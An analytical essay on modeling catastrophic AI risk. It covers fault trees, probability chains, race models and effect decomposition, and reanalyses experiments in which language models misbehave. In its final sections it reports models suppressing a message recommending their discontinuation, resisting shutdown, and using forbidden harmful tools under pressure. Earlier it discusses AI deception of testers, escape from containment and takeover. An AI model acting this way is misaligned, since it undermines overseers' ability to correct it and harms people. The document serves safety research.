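Engineers use fault trees to combine chains and separate routes in one diagram. They start with a disaster and work backwards to the events that could produce it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate is one minus the product of the probabilities that each event does not happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactor safety.

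Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, apply it to an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and seizes control. An AND gate joins six conditions:

- such an AI is possible
- people build the initial system
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals

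There are further gates below these. For example, an OR gate joins two ways people could build the initial system, by designing something new or by emulating a human brain. Emulation has its own AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running a simulation.

Whether the effects of two factors add or multiply depends mainly on the gate where they combine. If one factor makes it easier to build the initial system and another weakens containment, they combine at the top AND gate and their risk ratios multiply. If one speeds up new designs and the other speeds up brain emulation, they combine at an OR gate and their effects on the risk nearly add, as long as each route is unlikely. A single policy can also affect several conditions. Barrett and Baum show review boards influencing both whether people build the initial system and whether they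 use any containment. A board that halved the probability of each condition would cut the risk by three-quarters.

For some parts of the model, Barrett and Baum don't know which gate is right. They distinguish safety measures built into the AI before launch from those taken while it improves itself. If either kind is enough for safety, the AI is unsafe only when both fail, which is an AND gate. If safety requires both kinds, the AI is unsafe when either fails, which is an OR gate. They label the gate "AND/OR?" and do the same for four measures built in before launch, such as giving the AI safe goals and keeping its goals stable. For instance, safe goals might be useless if they are unstable, but an AI that remains open to correction might not need safe goals at the start.

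Barrett and Baum give no probabilities. To see how much the gate matters, suppose each measure independently fails 10% of the time.

| | Every measure must fail (AND) | One failure is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures | 1% | 19% |
| Four measures | 0.01% | 34.4% |

With four measures, the choice of gate changes the overall chance of failure by a factor of more than 3,000. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each possible gate a probability. If the OR and AND gates are equally likely, the overall chance of failure is 17.2%, almost all of it from the OR gate. Learning which gate is right would therefore be far more useful than estimating any of the failure rates precisely. It would also change how to divide effort, since every measure needs attention under an OR gate, while one very reliable measure would be enough under an AND gate.

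A model's wording can also leave it unclear whether two conditions are joined by an AND gate or an OR gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent "and" escaping containment. The second version seems to fit their argument better, because an AI that never becomes superintelligent lacks the means to escape.

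### Frameworks that multiply

The best-known chain for AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each of six conditions by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% |
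| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

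The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The original figures are now mainly of historical interest, particularly the first, which was a forecast of technical progress. Setting the first figure to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the product to 7.9%.

In this chain, two factors that act on different conditions have no multiplicative interaction unless one changes the other's effect. Racing could act on several conditions. Carlsmith mentions competition as a reason to deploy systems despite known problems, and expects cautious developers to feel pressure to follow less responsible ones. If racing made the third, fourth and fifth conditions each a quarter more likely, the overall probability would nearly double, from 5.1% to 10.0%.

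A proportional cut in any condition's probability reduces the overall probability by the same proportion, whether the step comes early or late in the chain. Which step to target therefore depends on how easily policy can change each one. Better alignment methods could lower the third probability, and better emergency plans could lower the fifth, but no safety programme can change whether human disempowerment would count as a catastrophe.

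Dan Hendrycks and co-authors use a shorter product, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. For AI, the hazard could be a system's tendency to attack computer networks, the exposure could be the number of networks it can reach, and the vulnerability could be the damage each would suffer. Murray and colleagues use a more detailed product for cyberattacks, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If AI multiplied these by 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.2, expected damage would be 5.4 times as high.

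Both products measure expected harm, so a four-cell table for them would contain amounts of harm instead of probabilities. Factors that act on different terms show no interaction on the ratio scale but a positive interaction on the difference scale. Halving exposure reduces expected harm as much as halving the hazard, which is a reason to invest in protecting networks even if nobody can make the AI systems safe. If one term is already zero, reducing the others has no effect.

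Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide defences against human extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive a global one. Extinction happens only if all three fail. If prevention fails 20% of the time, response then fails 30% of the time and resilience then fails 10% of the time, the risk of extinction is 0.6%. A war that doubled the failure rates of both response and resilience would quadruple that risk, because the ratios multiply. For the same reason, halving any one failure rate halves the risk. If the first dollars spent on each layer bring the largest proportional improvements, as seems likely for a neglected layer, funders should spread their money across all three.

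### Steps that fail for the same reason

Multiplying average failure rates gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where only one needs to work. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together, in which case using ten is no safer than using one.

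A shared cause can make joint failure much more likely even if it only partly determines whether each technique fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI systems are good at deceiving the people who test them, and that each of ten techniques fails 55% of the time if they are and 5% of the time if they are not. Each technique still fails 10% of the time on average, but all ten fail together about once in 4,000 cases, more than two million times as often as if their failures were independent.

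The same problem can arise in the two-stage example. Suppose that deception makes each stage 5.5% likely, and that without it each is 0.5% likely. With a 10% chance of deception, each stage still has an average probability of 1%. The baseline risk, however, is 10% of 5.5% × 5.5% plus 90% of 0.5% × 0.5%, which comes to 0.0325% instead of 0.01%. If rushed testing still doubles the probability of stage one and poor monitoring still multiplies that of stage two by five, with or without deception, the results are:

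| | Independent stages | Stages with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.01% | 0.0325% |
| Rushed testing only | 0.02% | 0.065% |
| Poor monitoring only | 0.05% | 0.1625% |
| Both | 0.10% | 0.325% |
| IC | 0.04 points | 0.13 points |
| Multiplicative interaction | 1 | 1 |

The shared cause more than triples every risk and IC, but the multiplicative interaction is still one. Ignoring the shared cause would therefore undervalue both remedies without changing which is better. This is a point in favour of ratios, although it depends on each factor having the same proportional effect with and without deception. A third remedy is to prevent deception, the shared cause, which would cut the baseline risk by 92%, to 0.0025%, while halving the probability of either stage would cut it by 50%.

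When there are separate routes to catastrophe, a shared cause lowers the total risk. If the 5% route in the earlier example led to catastrophe only when the 10% route did too, the total risk would be 10% instead of 14.5%. Assuming independence tends to understate the risk when several things must go wrong together, and to overstate it when any one of them is enough.

Dung and Mai examine how far alignment methods share causes of failure by comparing seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, including sudden jumps in capability, early deception and collusion between AI systems. Three of the methods are cheap to add to current training. Two of these, learning from AI ratings and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one, are vulnerable to the same six conditions. The third, learning from human ratings, is vulnerable to five of those six. Six of the seven methods could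 fail because a system behaves well in training but generalises dangerously elsewhere.

Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory. Their table records whether a condition could defeat a method, not how likely the condition is or how often two methods would fail together. The table is good evidence against treating the three cheap methods as independent layers, but it can't be used to estimate how correlated their failures are.

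One of the seven conditions is a developer's unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", meaning the cost or loss of performance that a safe method requires. Dung and Mai think private laboratories are unlikely to accept a high tax because they fear falling behind. The methods with the highest tax include "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own. Racing could therefore weaken each layer separately and also push developers towards low-tax methods, which tend to fail for the same reasons.

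Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if its failures are less correlated with those of existing ones. Suppose the current method fails 10% of the time. Adding a second method that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does, would lower the joint failure rate to 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, would lower it to 2%. Dung and Mai consider debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, a promising match for representation engineering, which changes how a model represents concepts such as honesty. On their analysis, the two together cover almost every condition except dangerous generalisation, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

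Researchers know how to represent shared causes but often leave them out. Murray and colleagues use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. In such a diagram, an attacker's skill can influence several steps in an attack. But for computational reasons they do not model every dependency. They acknowledge that more attackers would probably try if success became more likely, and that their model does not capture this. Suppose there are either ten attackers with a 5% chance of success each or thirty with a 15% chance each, and both cases are equally likely. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives 20 × 10%, or two expected successes, but the correct average is 2.5.

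Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current models assume their parameters are independent and that this is "rarely justified". An AI model that writes malicious software well is probably also good at evading detection. The number of pairs to consider grows from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten, and estimating the correlations can add more uncertainty than it removes. Models also leave out many scenarios, so participants thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk. Carlsmith says the same of his own chain of six conditions, since a catastrophe could happen without all of them.

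Carlsmith's product of conditional probabilities doesn't require the conditions to be independent, because each estimate takes the earlier conditions as given. In practice, he warns, people may not fully imagine what they would believe if the earlier conditions had come true, and so may treat the conditions as less related than they are. People may also be reluctant to call any condition nearly certain, which can push the product down as the number of conditions grows. Carlsmith checked his result with a three-condition version and again got about 5%, but he notes that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

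Racing may change the probability of a shared cause. In the two-stage example with deception, suppose racing raises the chance of deceptive systems from 10% to 20% and does nothing else. The average probability of each stage then rises from 1% to 1.5%. The actual risk is 0.0625%, almost three times the 0.0225% obtained by multiplying the two stages' new averages. Bayesian networks can include this effect, but standard ones can't contain feedback loops, so a race in which rivals respond to one another needs a model of their strategic choices.

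## What race models imply when racing also causes misalignment

Race models show how much risk each developer or state would choose to take, given what it wants. In the best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 - s, where s is the winner's safety level, so the losers' precautions make no difference to that probability.

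A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 - e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, which it values more when enmity is high, but also makes a disaster more likely if it wins. In equilibrium these two effects balance, and no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Cutting safety can add at most one point to a team's score, so capability usually decides the race when μ is large.

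The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If each of n teams knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of its capability divided by k, up to a maximum of 1, where

k = e(n - 1) + 1

With two teams and an enmity of 1, for example, k is 2, so a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5. Weaker teams take more risk, but the most capable team still wins. Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster:

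- 1 - nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ is less than k
- (k/μ)ⁿ/(n + 1) if μ is at least k

### Interaction between the number of teams and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues plot the risk for different numbers of teams and levels of enmity, but they don't calculate interactions. The table below is a new calculation from their formula, with illustrative parameter values. It compares five teams with two, and enmity of 1 with enmity of 0.5.

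| μ | Two teams, low enmity | Five teams, low enmity | Two teams, high enmity | Five teams, high enmity | IC (points) | Multiplicative interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 18.8% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 7.6 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 50.0% | 26.9 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 25.7 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 0.75% | 0.04% | 1.33% | 0.52% | -0.1 | 7.23 |

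When μ is 2, the joint risk is more than additive and less than multiplicative, as in the high-risk example. Raising μ to 3 leaves IC positive but moves the multiplicative interaction from below one to above one. When μ is 4, the interaction is a crossover, because extra teams slightly lower the risk if enmity is low and quadruple it if enmity is high.

When μ is 10, extra teams lower the risk at both levels of enmity. Only weak teams take risks in this version of the model, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. High enmity multiplies the risk by 1.8 with two teams and by 12.9 with five, but it adds slightly fewer percentage points with five, so IC is negative. The exact zero when μ is 1 is a coincidence. If low enmity were set at 0.75 instead of 0.5, IC would be -0.6 points.

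The interaction also depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the risk is 1 - μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. When μ is 2, the four risks are 0%, 20%, 0% and 60%, in the order of the table. IC is 40 points, and the multiplicative interaction is undefined because the baseline is zero. If every team knows every capability, IC is 3.2 points and the multiplicative interaction is 0.82. So even someone who fully accepted the model couldn't say how strongly the two factors interact, or in some cases in which direction, without knowing how much capability matters and how much rivals know about one another, and nobody has measured either for AI.

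### What later models change

In the original model, the slightest lead in score guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) make winning probabilistic, with odds that improve as the lead grows. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves the odds, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Their model also qualifies Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. The second effect dominates only in highly decisive races. In an earlier draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that enmity does more harm when the race is decisive. This is a claim about interaction, though the draft's introduction doesn't specify an additive or multiplicative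 scale.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn more about a technology and choose in each period whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, a state that is behind doesn't gamble, so the shared risk rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the state that is behind is fairly capable, it cuts corners to win, so the shared risk falls when it catches up. Enmity and the closeness of the race therefore have a crossover interaction. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game in which falling behind also led people to take more risks.

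The models disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but less so when there are many rivals to beat. Two competitors are therefore the worst case, provided that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe. In Polborn's numerical example, where the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, the odds of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium are

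απ(N - 1)/(N(N + π))

Here N is the number of players, α is the decisiveness of the contest, and π is the value of winning to the keenest player, relative to the loss from a catastrophe. If π is 0.1, the formula gives these risks:

| | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Five players | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| Two players | 6.7% | 41.7% |

If the two risk factors are a two-player race and a decisive contest, IC is 7.5 points and the multiplicative interaction is 0.88. There is no interaction on the odds scale, because a tenfold increase in α multiplies the odds by ten for any number of players. This reflects the form of the equation more than any fact about AI. Polborn also shows that maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium, so these figures assume that the players coordinate on the safest equilibrium.

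*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper that Polborn co-wrote, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. The effect of giving each firm more resources changes sign at a critical number of firms, which is another crossover. An article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) says that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then invest in both safety and speed. Above the critical number, firms expect building the AI to do them more harm than good, but they still try to win the race because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway.

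*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supplies all four cells for a pair of factors. It models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories hurry because they compete for a commercial prize and because each ignores the two-thirds of the danger from its own speed that falls on the others.

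| | Each laboratory counts all the danger it adds | Each counts only a third |
|---|---|---|
| No contest for the prize | 6% | 12% |
| Contest for the prize | 33% | 75% |

IC is 36 points, while the multiplicative interaction is only about 1.1. The interaction is large in percentage points because a laboratory that counts a third of the danger needs only a third as much private gain to justify the same increase in speed. Removing the contest alone would lower the risk by 63 points, making each laboratory count all the danger would lower it by 42, and doing both would lower it by 69. Removing the contest therefore accounts for 91% of the total reduction if done first and 39% if done second. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced an assumed speed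 of development.

### When danger affects the race

A four-cell table compares misaligned with aligned systems while holding racing fixed, but in several of these models developers race faster when the technology gets safer. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk to 53.6% even though they race harder. Stafford and colleagues find that faster racing can outweigh the improvement in safety, so that safer technology increases the total risk, but that past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce it.

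The models also differ on whether danger deters racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop, and a higher risk of disaster makes it easier for them to sustain a slower pace. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect because it lowers every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when each decides whether to deploy before the others. Good news about alignment could therefore lead firms that had slowed down out of fear to race again under the first model, but it would not change when players deploy under the second.

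Some of the models don't give a single probability for each cell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that at intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find something similar when they vary how quickly each of two firms notices that the other has stopped and how confident it is that the other is rational. If both firms observe each other instantly and know each other to be rational, they stop at or before a definite level of technology. With slow detection and low confidence, they race until disaster is certain. With intermediate confidence, stopping immediately and racing to ruin can both be equilibria, and faster detection may at first make things worse by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop. Calculating IC then requires an assumption about which equilibrium will occur, or how likely each one is.

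### Racing as a cause of misalignment

In all the models where developers choose how much effort to put into safety, competition increases risk by reducing that effort. This makes misalignment partly a result of racing. Armstrong and colleagues' model is an extreme case. If "misaligned" means that the winner's AI turns out unsafe, misalignment always leads to disaster and disaster never happens without it, whatever the number of teams. In a table for racing and misalignment, p00 and p01 would be 0%, p10 and p11 would be 100%, and IC would be zero. When μ is 2 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33.3% to 66.7% purely by making misalignment more likely. The interactions calculated above are between two causes of misalignment, not between racing and misalignment.

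In Gan's model, laboratories accumulate safety knowledge over time, which reduces the danger at every later level of capability. Racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while a common speed limit chosen in their joint interest would extend it to 69 months. At the model's rate of learning, the knowledge gained by the end cuts the danger to 21% of its original level in the first case and 0.3% in the second. Racing is harmful in the model only because it leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. Without that learning, slower development would increase the risk, because people would be exposed to dangerous systems for more months.

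Both results follow from how the models are built, so neither is evidence that racing has no other effects. For instance, hurried developers may have weaker safeguards against a system that is already misaligned. The race models leave this out, but the chain models of AI risk allow for it. Someone who thinks racing both causes misalignment and weakens safeguards against it needs a way to separate the two effects.

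### Splitting the effect of racing into four parts

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele devised the four-way decomposition, which divides a factor's total effect into the parts that involve mediation only, interaction only, both or neither. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out the method in detail.

In the high-risk example, suppose the chance of misalignment is 20% without racing and 50% with it. The overall risk without racing is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%. With racing, it is 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 32% = 20%. The total effect of racing is 12.8 percentage points.

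A set of 100 possible futures shows where these points come from. In 20 of them, AI systems are misaligned whether or not there is a race, in 30 they are misaligned only if there is a race, and in 50 they are aligned either way. This assumes that racing never prevents misalignment. Racing by itself adds 4 points of risk in each of the 100 futures. In the 20 where systems would be misaligned anyway, it adds another 8 points by making the misalignment more dangerous. In the 30 where racing causes the misalignment, it adds another 24 points: 16 that misalignment would add even without a race, and 8 because the race makes it more dangerous.

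| Part of the effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect: neither mediation nor interaction | p01 - p00 | 4.0 |
| Interaction without mediation | 20% × IC | 1.6 |
| Interaction with mediation | (50% - 20%) × IC | 2.4 |
| Mediation alone | (50% - 20%) × (p10 - p00) | 4.8 |
| Total | | 12.8 |

The last two parts are easy to confuse because racing causes the misalignment in both. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* explains the difference with a medical example. Smoking may widen the venules, which are small veins. The effect through the venules is mediation alone if wider venules would raise the risk of a stroke even in someone who didn't smoke, and interaction with mediation if they raise it only in smokers.

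Mediation accounts for 7.2 of the 12.8 points (56%) and interaction for 4.0 points (31%). These shares overlap because both include the 2.4 points for interaction with mediation. IC is 8 points throughout, but its contribution depends on how common misalignment is. If racing raised the chance of misalignment from 1% to 2% instead, the two interaction parts would total only 0.16 points.

### What alignment work could remove

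Alignment work that completely prevented misalignment would remove 8.8 of the 12.8 points that racing adds. The other 4 points are the direct effect, which only less racing could remove. If alignment work only kept racing developers from being more careless than others, the chance of misalignment would stay at 20%. That would remove the 7.2 mediated points and leave 5.6.

Counting mediation can change which problem it is better to solve. Suppose there is a race and the overall risk is 20%.

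| | Ending racing saves | Ending misalignment saves |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment is 50% likely with or without racing | 8 points | 12 points |
| Racing raises it from 20% to 50% | 12.8 points | 12 points |

If racing doesn't affect alignment, ending misalignment is clearly better than ending the race. If racing causes much of the misalignment, ending the race is slightly better, even though all four cells of the table are the same. The two remedies also overlap more in the second case. Ending both reduces risk by 16 points in either row, but the separate reductions add up to 4 points more than that in the first row and 8.8 points more in the second.

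A treaty to end the race would reduce the risk by the full 12.8 points only if it slowed developers down while they were still doing the work that determines whether their systems are aligned. If it came into force after developers had trained their systems, it would not repair any that were misaligned. The chance of misalignment would still be 50%, and ending the race would reduce the risk by only 8 points.

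The size of the direct effect also depends on the level at which misalignment is held fixed. Racing adds 4 points if no systems are misaligned and 12 points if all of them are. In the second case, the interaction without mediation becomes -6.4, so the mediated parts and the total don't change. The 4-point figure shows how much of racing's effect would remain if alignment work succeeded, while the 12-point figure is more relevant for someone who expects that work to fail.

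### What a causal reading requires

Interpreting the four parts causally requires the assumptions about confounding listed in *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*. For the direct effect, there must be no unmeasured confounders between racing and catastrophe, or between misalignment and catastrophe. The other three parts also require that there are none between racing and misalignment, and that racing doesn't affect anything that influences both misalignment and catastrophe.

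That last assumption is probably false for AI. A developer in a hurry may hire fewer safety researchers, which makes it both more likely to build a misaligned system and less able to contain one. The number of safety researchers is then a confounder that racing affects, and measuring it would not be enough to make the usual estimates of the three parts valid. With good enough data, an analyst could still estimate the direct effect, which shows how much of the harm of racing would remain if misalignment were eliminated.

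The decomposition also assumes that racing comes before misalignment, but in Gan's model progress on safety makes laboratories race faster. Analysts can address this by assigning a date to each factor, for example by asking how racing in 2027 affects the alignment of systems deployed in 2028, and how both affect the risk of a catastrophe in 2029. Any influence of the 2028 systems on later racing would then count as one of the ways misalignment causes harm.

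## What experiments on language models and people show

Researchers who assign the factors themselves avoid most problems with confounders. In a factorial experiment, they vary two or more factors independently, so that every combination occurs. Suppose they run a language model 4,000 times on the same office task and toss two coins before each run. One coin decides whether the model's goal conflicts with its employer's, and the other decides whether anyone will check its work. About 1,000 runs fall into each of the four cells, and apart from chance, only the two factors can explain differences between the cells. If the researchers instead changed one factor at a time from the same starting point, they would observe only three cells and couldn't calculate any interaction, because they would be missing p11.

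Researchers can measure how often language models or people misbehave under conditions that resemble some part of the problem, but they cannot randomly assign whether the AI industry races or whether its systems are misaligned.

### Twelve factors at once

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a large experiment of this kind. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) put 23 language models into 11 simulated work environments, in roles such as email assistant, spam filter and security analyst. Each environment gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning action it takes on its own against norms or human intentions. For example, a model sorting a chief executive's messages could suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model.

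The researchers varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing goals. These included a threat of replacement and human review of the model's actions. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant material. The factors have more than seven million possible combinations, so the researchers set each factor at random, independently of the others, and collected 628,653 samples.

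Giving the model a goal had one of the largest effects, as did putting its goal in conflict with people's. When either factor clearly changed a model's behaviour in an environment, it increased misconduct 92% of the time. Instructions to act independently or to avoid misaligned behaviour also had large effects. Overall, the strategic and non-strategic factors predicted behaviour about equally well.

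The effect of goal conflict on the more capable models depends heavily on one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of samples, but almost never without a goal conflict. Three-quarters of the samples included a conflict, so the model must have failed in about 71% of those. However, it often asked the user for clarification first, which may have been sensible. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly among the more capable half of the models. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, have since been superseded.

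The design allows for interactions, but the main statistical model is a logistic regression with no interaction terms, so it assumes that odds ratios multiply. If a goal doubles the odds of misconduct and a conflict triples them, the model will predict that both together multiply the odds by six, even if the observed odds for that combination are different.

The researchers ran one exploratory test for interactions. They checked whether the prospect of misconduct achieving something affected a model's behavior more when the model had a goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions, or when it had particular reasoning instructions. They found no significant interactions. They didn't test further because estimates of interactions are less certain, many interactions would probably average out across models and environments, and interactions are probably smaller than the effects of single factors.

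The first reason is a good one even with so many samples. Only 11% of them had no stated goal, 15% involved misconduct that would achieve nothing, and 1.7% had both, which is about 40 samples for each pairing of a model with an environment. The second reason is more a limit of the analysis than a reassurance, since two interactions that cancel out on average could each matter where they occur. The test also involved a factor that had little effect by itself, so it provides little evidence about goals and threats.

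In another check, the researchers ran the same configurations 30 times each for a few model-environment pairs to estimate how predictable the behaviour was. Their regression captured only about half of what was predictable on average, even after they added environment-specific factors. Interactions could account for some of the rest, but so could details missing from the regression, such as which transcripts a model had to review.

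### Converting odds ratios into percentage points

One reason Järviniemi and colleagues prefer relative effects is that changes between versions of a test help to distinguish between explanations of a model's behavior. If a model resists shutdown in a test, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be one that could push a model into almost anything. Comparing the rate of resistance in versions with and without a threat to the model helps to tell these explanations apart, while the rate in a single version does not.

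The other reason is that Järviniemi and colleagues consider a rise from 1% to 5% much more significant than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. The odds ratio is 5.2 for the first and 1.17 for the second. They also like that rises from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% count as about the same effect, because each roughly doubles the odds.

This is a good argument when the aim is to explain behaviour. A factor that never prevents misconduct is responsible for four of every five cases if it raises the rate from 1% to 5%, but only four of every 54 if it raises the rate from 50% to 54%. For someone choosing safeguards, though, removing the factor would prevent 40 cases per 1,000 runs in either situation. And the rises from 1% to 2% and from 33% to 50% count as equal on the odds scale, but they add 10 and 170 cases per 1,000 runs, respectively.

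Järviniemi and colleagues also publish the number of cases for every model in every environment. In one of the email environments, OpenAI's o3 misbehaved in 2% of samples and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%. A factor that doubled the odds for both would add roughly 2 percentage points to o3's rate and 16 to Sonnet 4.5's, so removing it would prevent far more misbehavior in Sonnet 4.5.

A model without interaction on the odds scale still implies additive interaction, and the baseline risk determines whether it is positive or negative. The table below assumes two factors that each double the odds, so together they quadruple them.

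| Baseline | One factor | Both factors | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | +0.9 points |
| 10% | 18.2% | 30.8% | +4.4 points |
| 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 80% | -3.3 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 97.3% | -2.2 points |

For two such factors, IC is positive when the baseline is below one-third and negative when it is above. The remedies are therefore partial substitutes at a baseline of 1% and complements at 50%. If a research team reports only the two odds ratios, readers cannot tell which case applies.

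### Rising pressure on AI agents

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) reports the absolute rates at which 12 models use a forbidden tool under increasing pressure. Each model has to complete a task in a simulated setting related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the spread of AI systems beyond human control. It has a safe tool and a forbidden one, but the safe tool always returns an error, so only the forbidden one can complete the task. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would do. If the model doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages, each applying more pressure than the last.

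On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. In some runs, Sehwag and colleagues also gave the tool a harmless-sounding name without changing its function or the warnings about it, which raised the final average to 64.2%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the new name alone raised the figure from 15.8% to 59.3%.

Pressure and naming combine into four conditions, and Sehwag and colleagues give separate scores for all but harmless names without pressure. They do report what share of each model's failures happened before the first pressure message, so multiplying that share by the model's final score gives an estimate of the missing score. For the original names, the same method gives estimates within about a point of the published scores.

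| | Neither | Pressure only | Harmless name only (estimated) | Both | IC | Multiplicative interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 32.5% | 64.2% | 3.4 points | 0.78 |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 33.2% | 59.3% | 18.1 points | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 21.4% | 47.1% | 17.1 points | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 49.9% | 84.3% | -7.5 points | 0.79 |

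On average, as in the high-risk example, the joint effect is more than additive and less than multiplicative, but the models differ greatly. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which rarely misbehave at the baseline, pressure and a harmless name together raise the rate of misbehavior by many more percentage points than the sum of their separate effects. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, IC is negative, but the rule for independent causes predicts a joint rate of 83.3%, close to the actual 84.3%. IC is probably negative because each factor leaves fewer well-behaved runs for the other to change, not because the factors weaken each other.

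Pressure and time are hard to separate in this design. The score counts a scenario as a failure if the model uses the forbidden tool at any point, so it cannot fall as the run continues. GPT-4o's score, for example, rises from 4.7% to 46.1%. A model with a constant 4.7% chance of using the tool at each of the 13 stages, regardless of pressure, would reach 46.5%.

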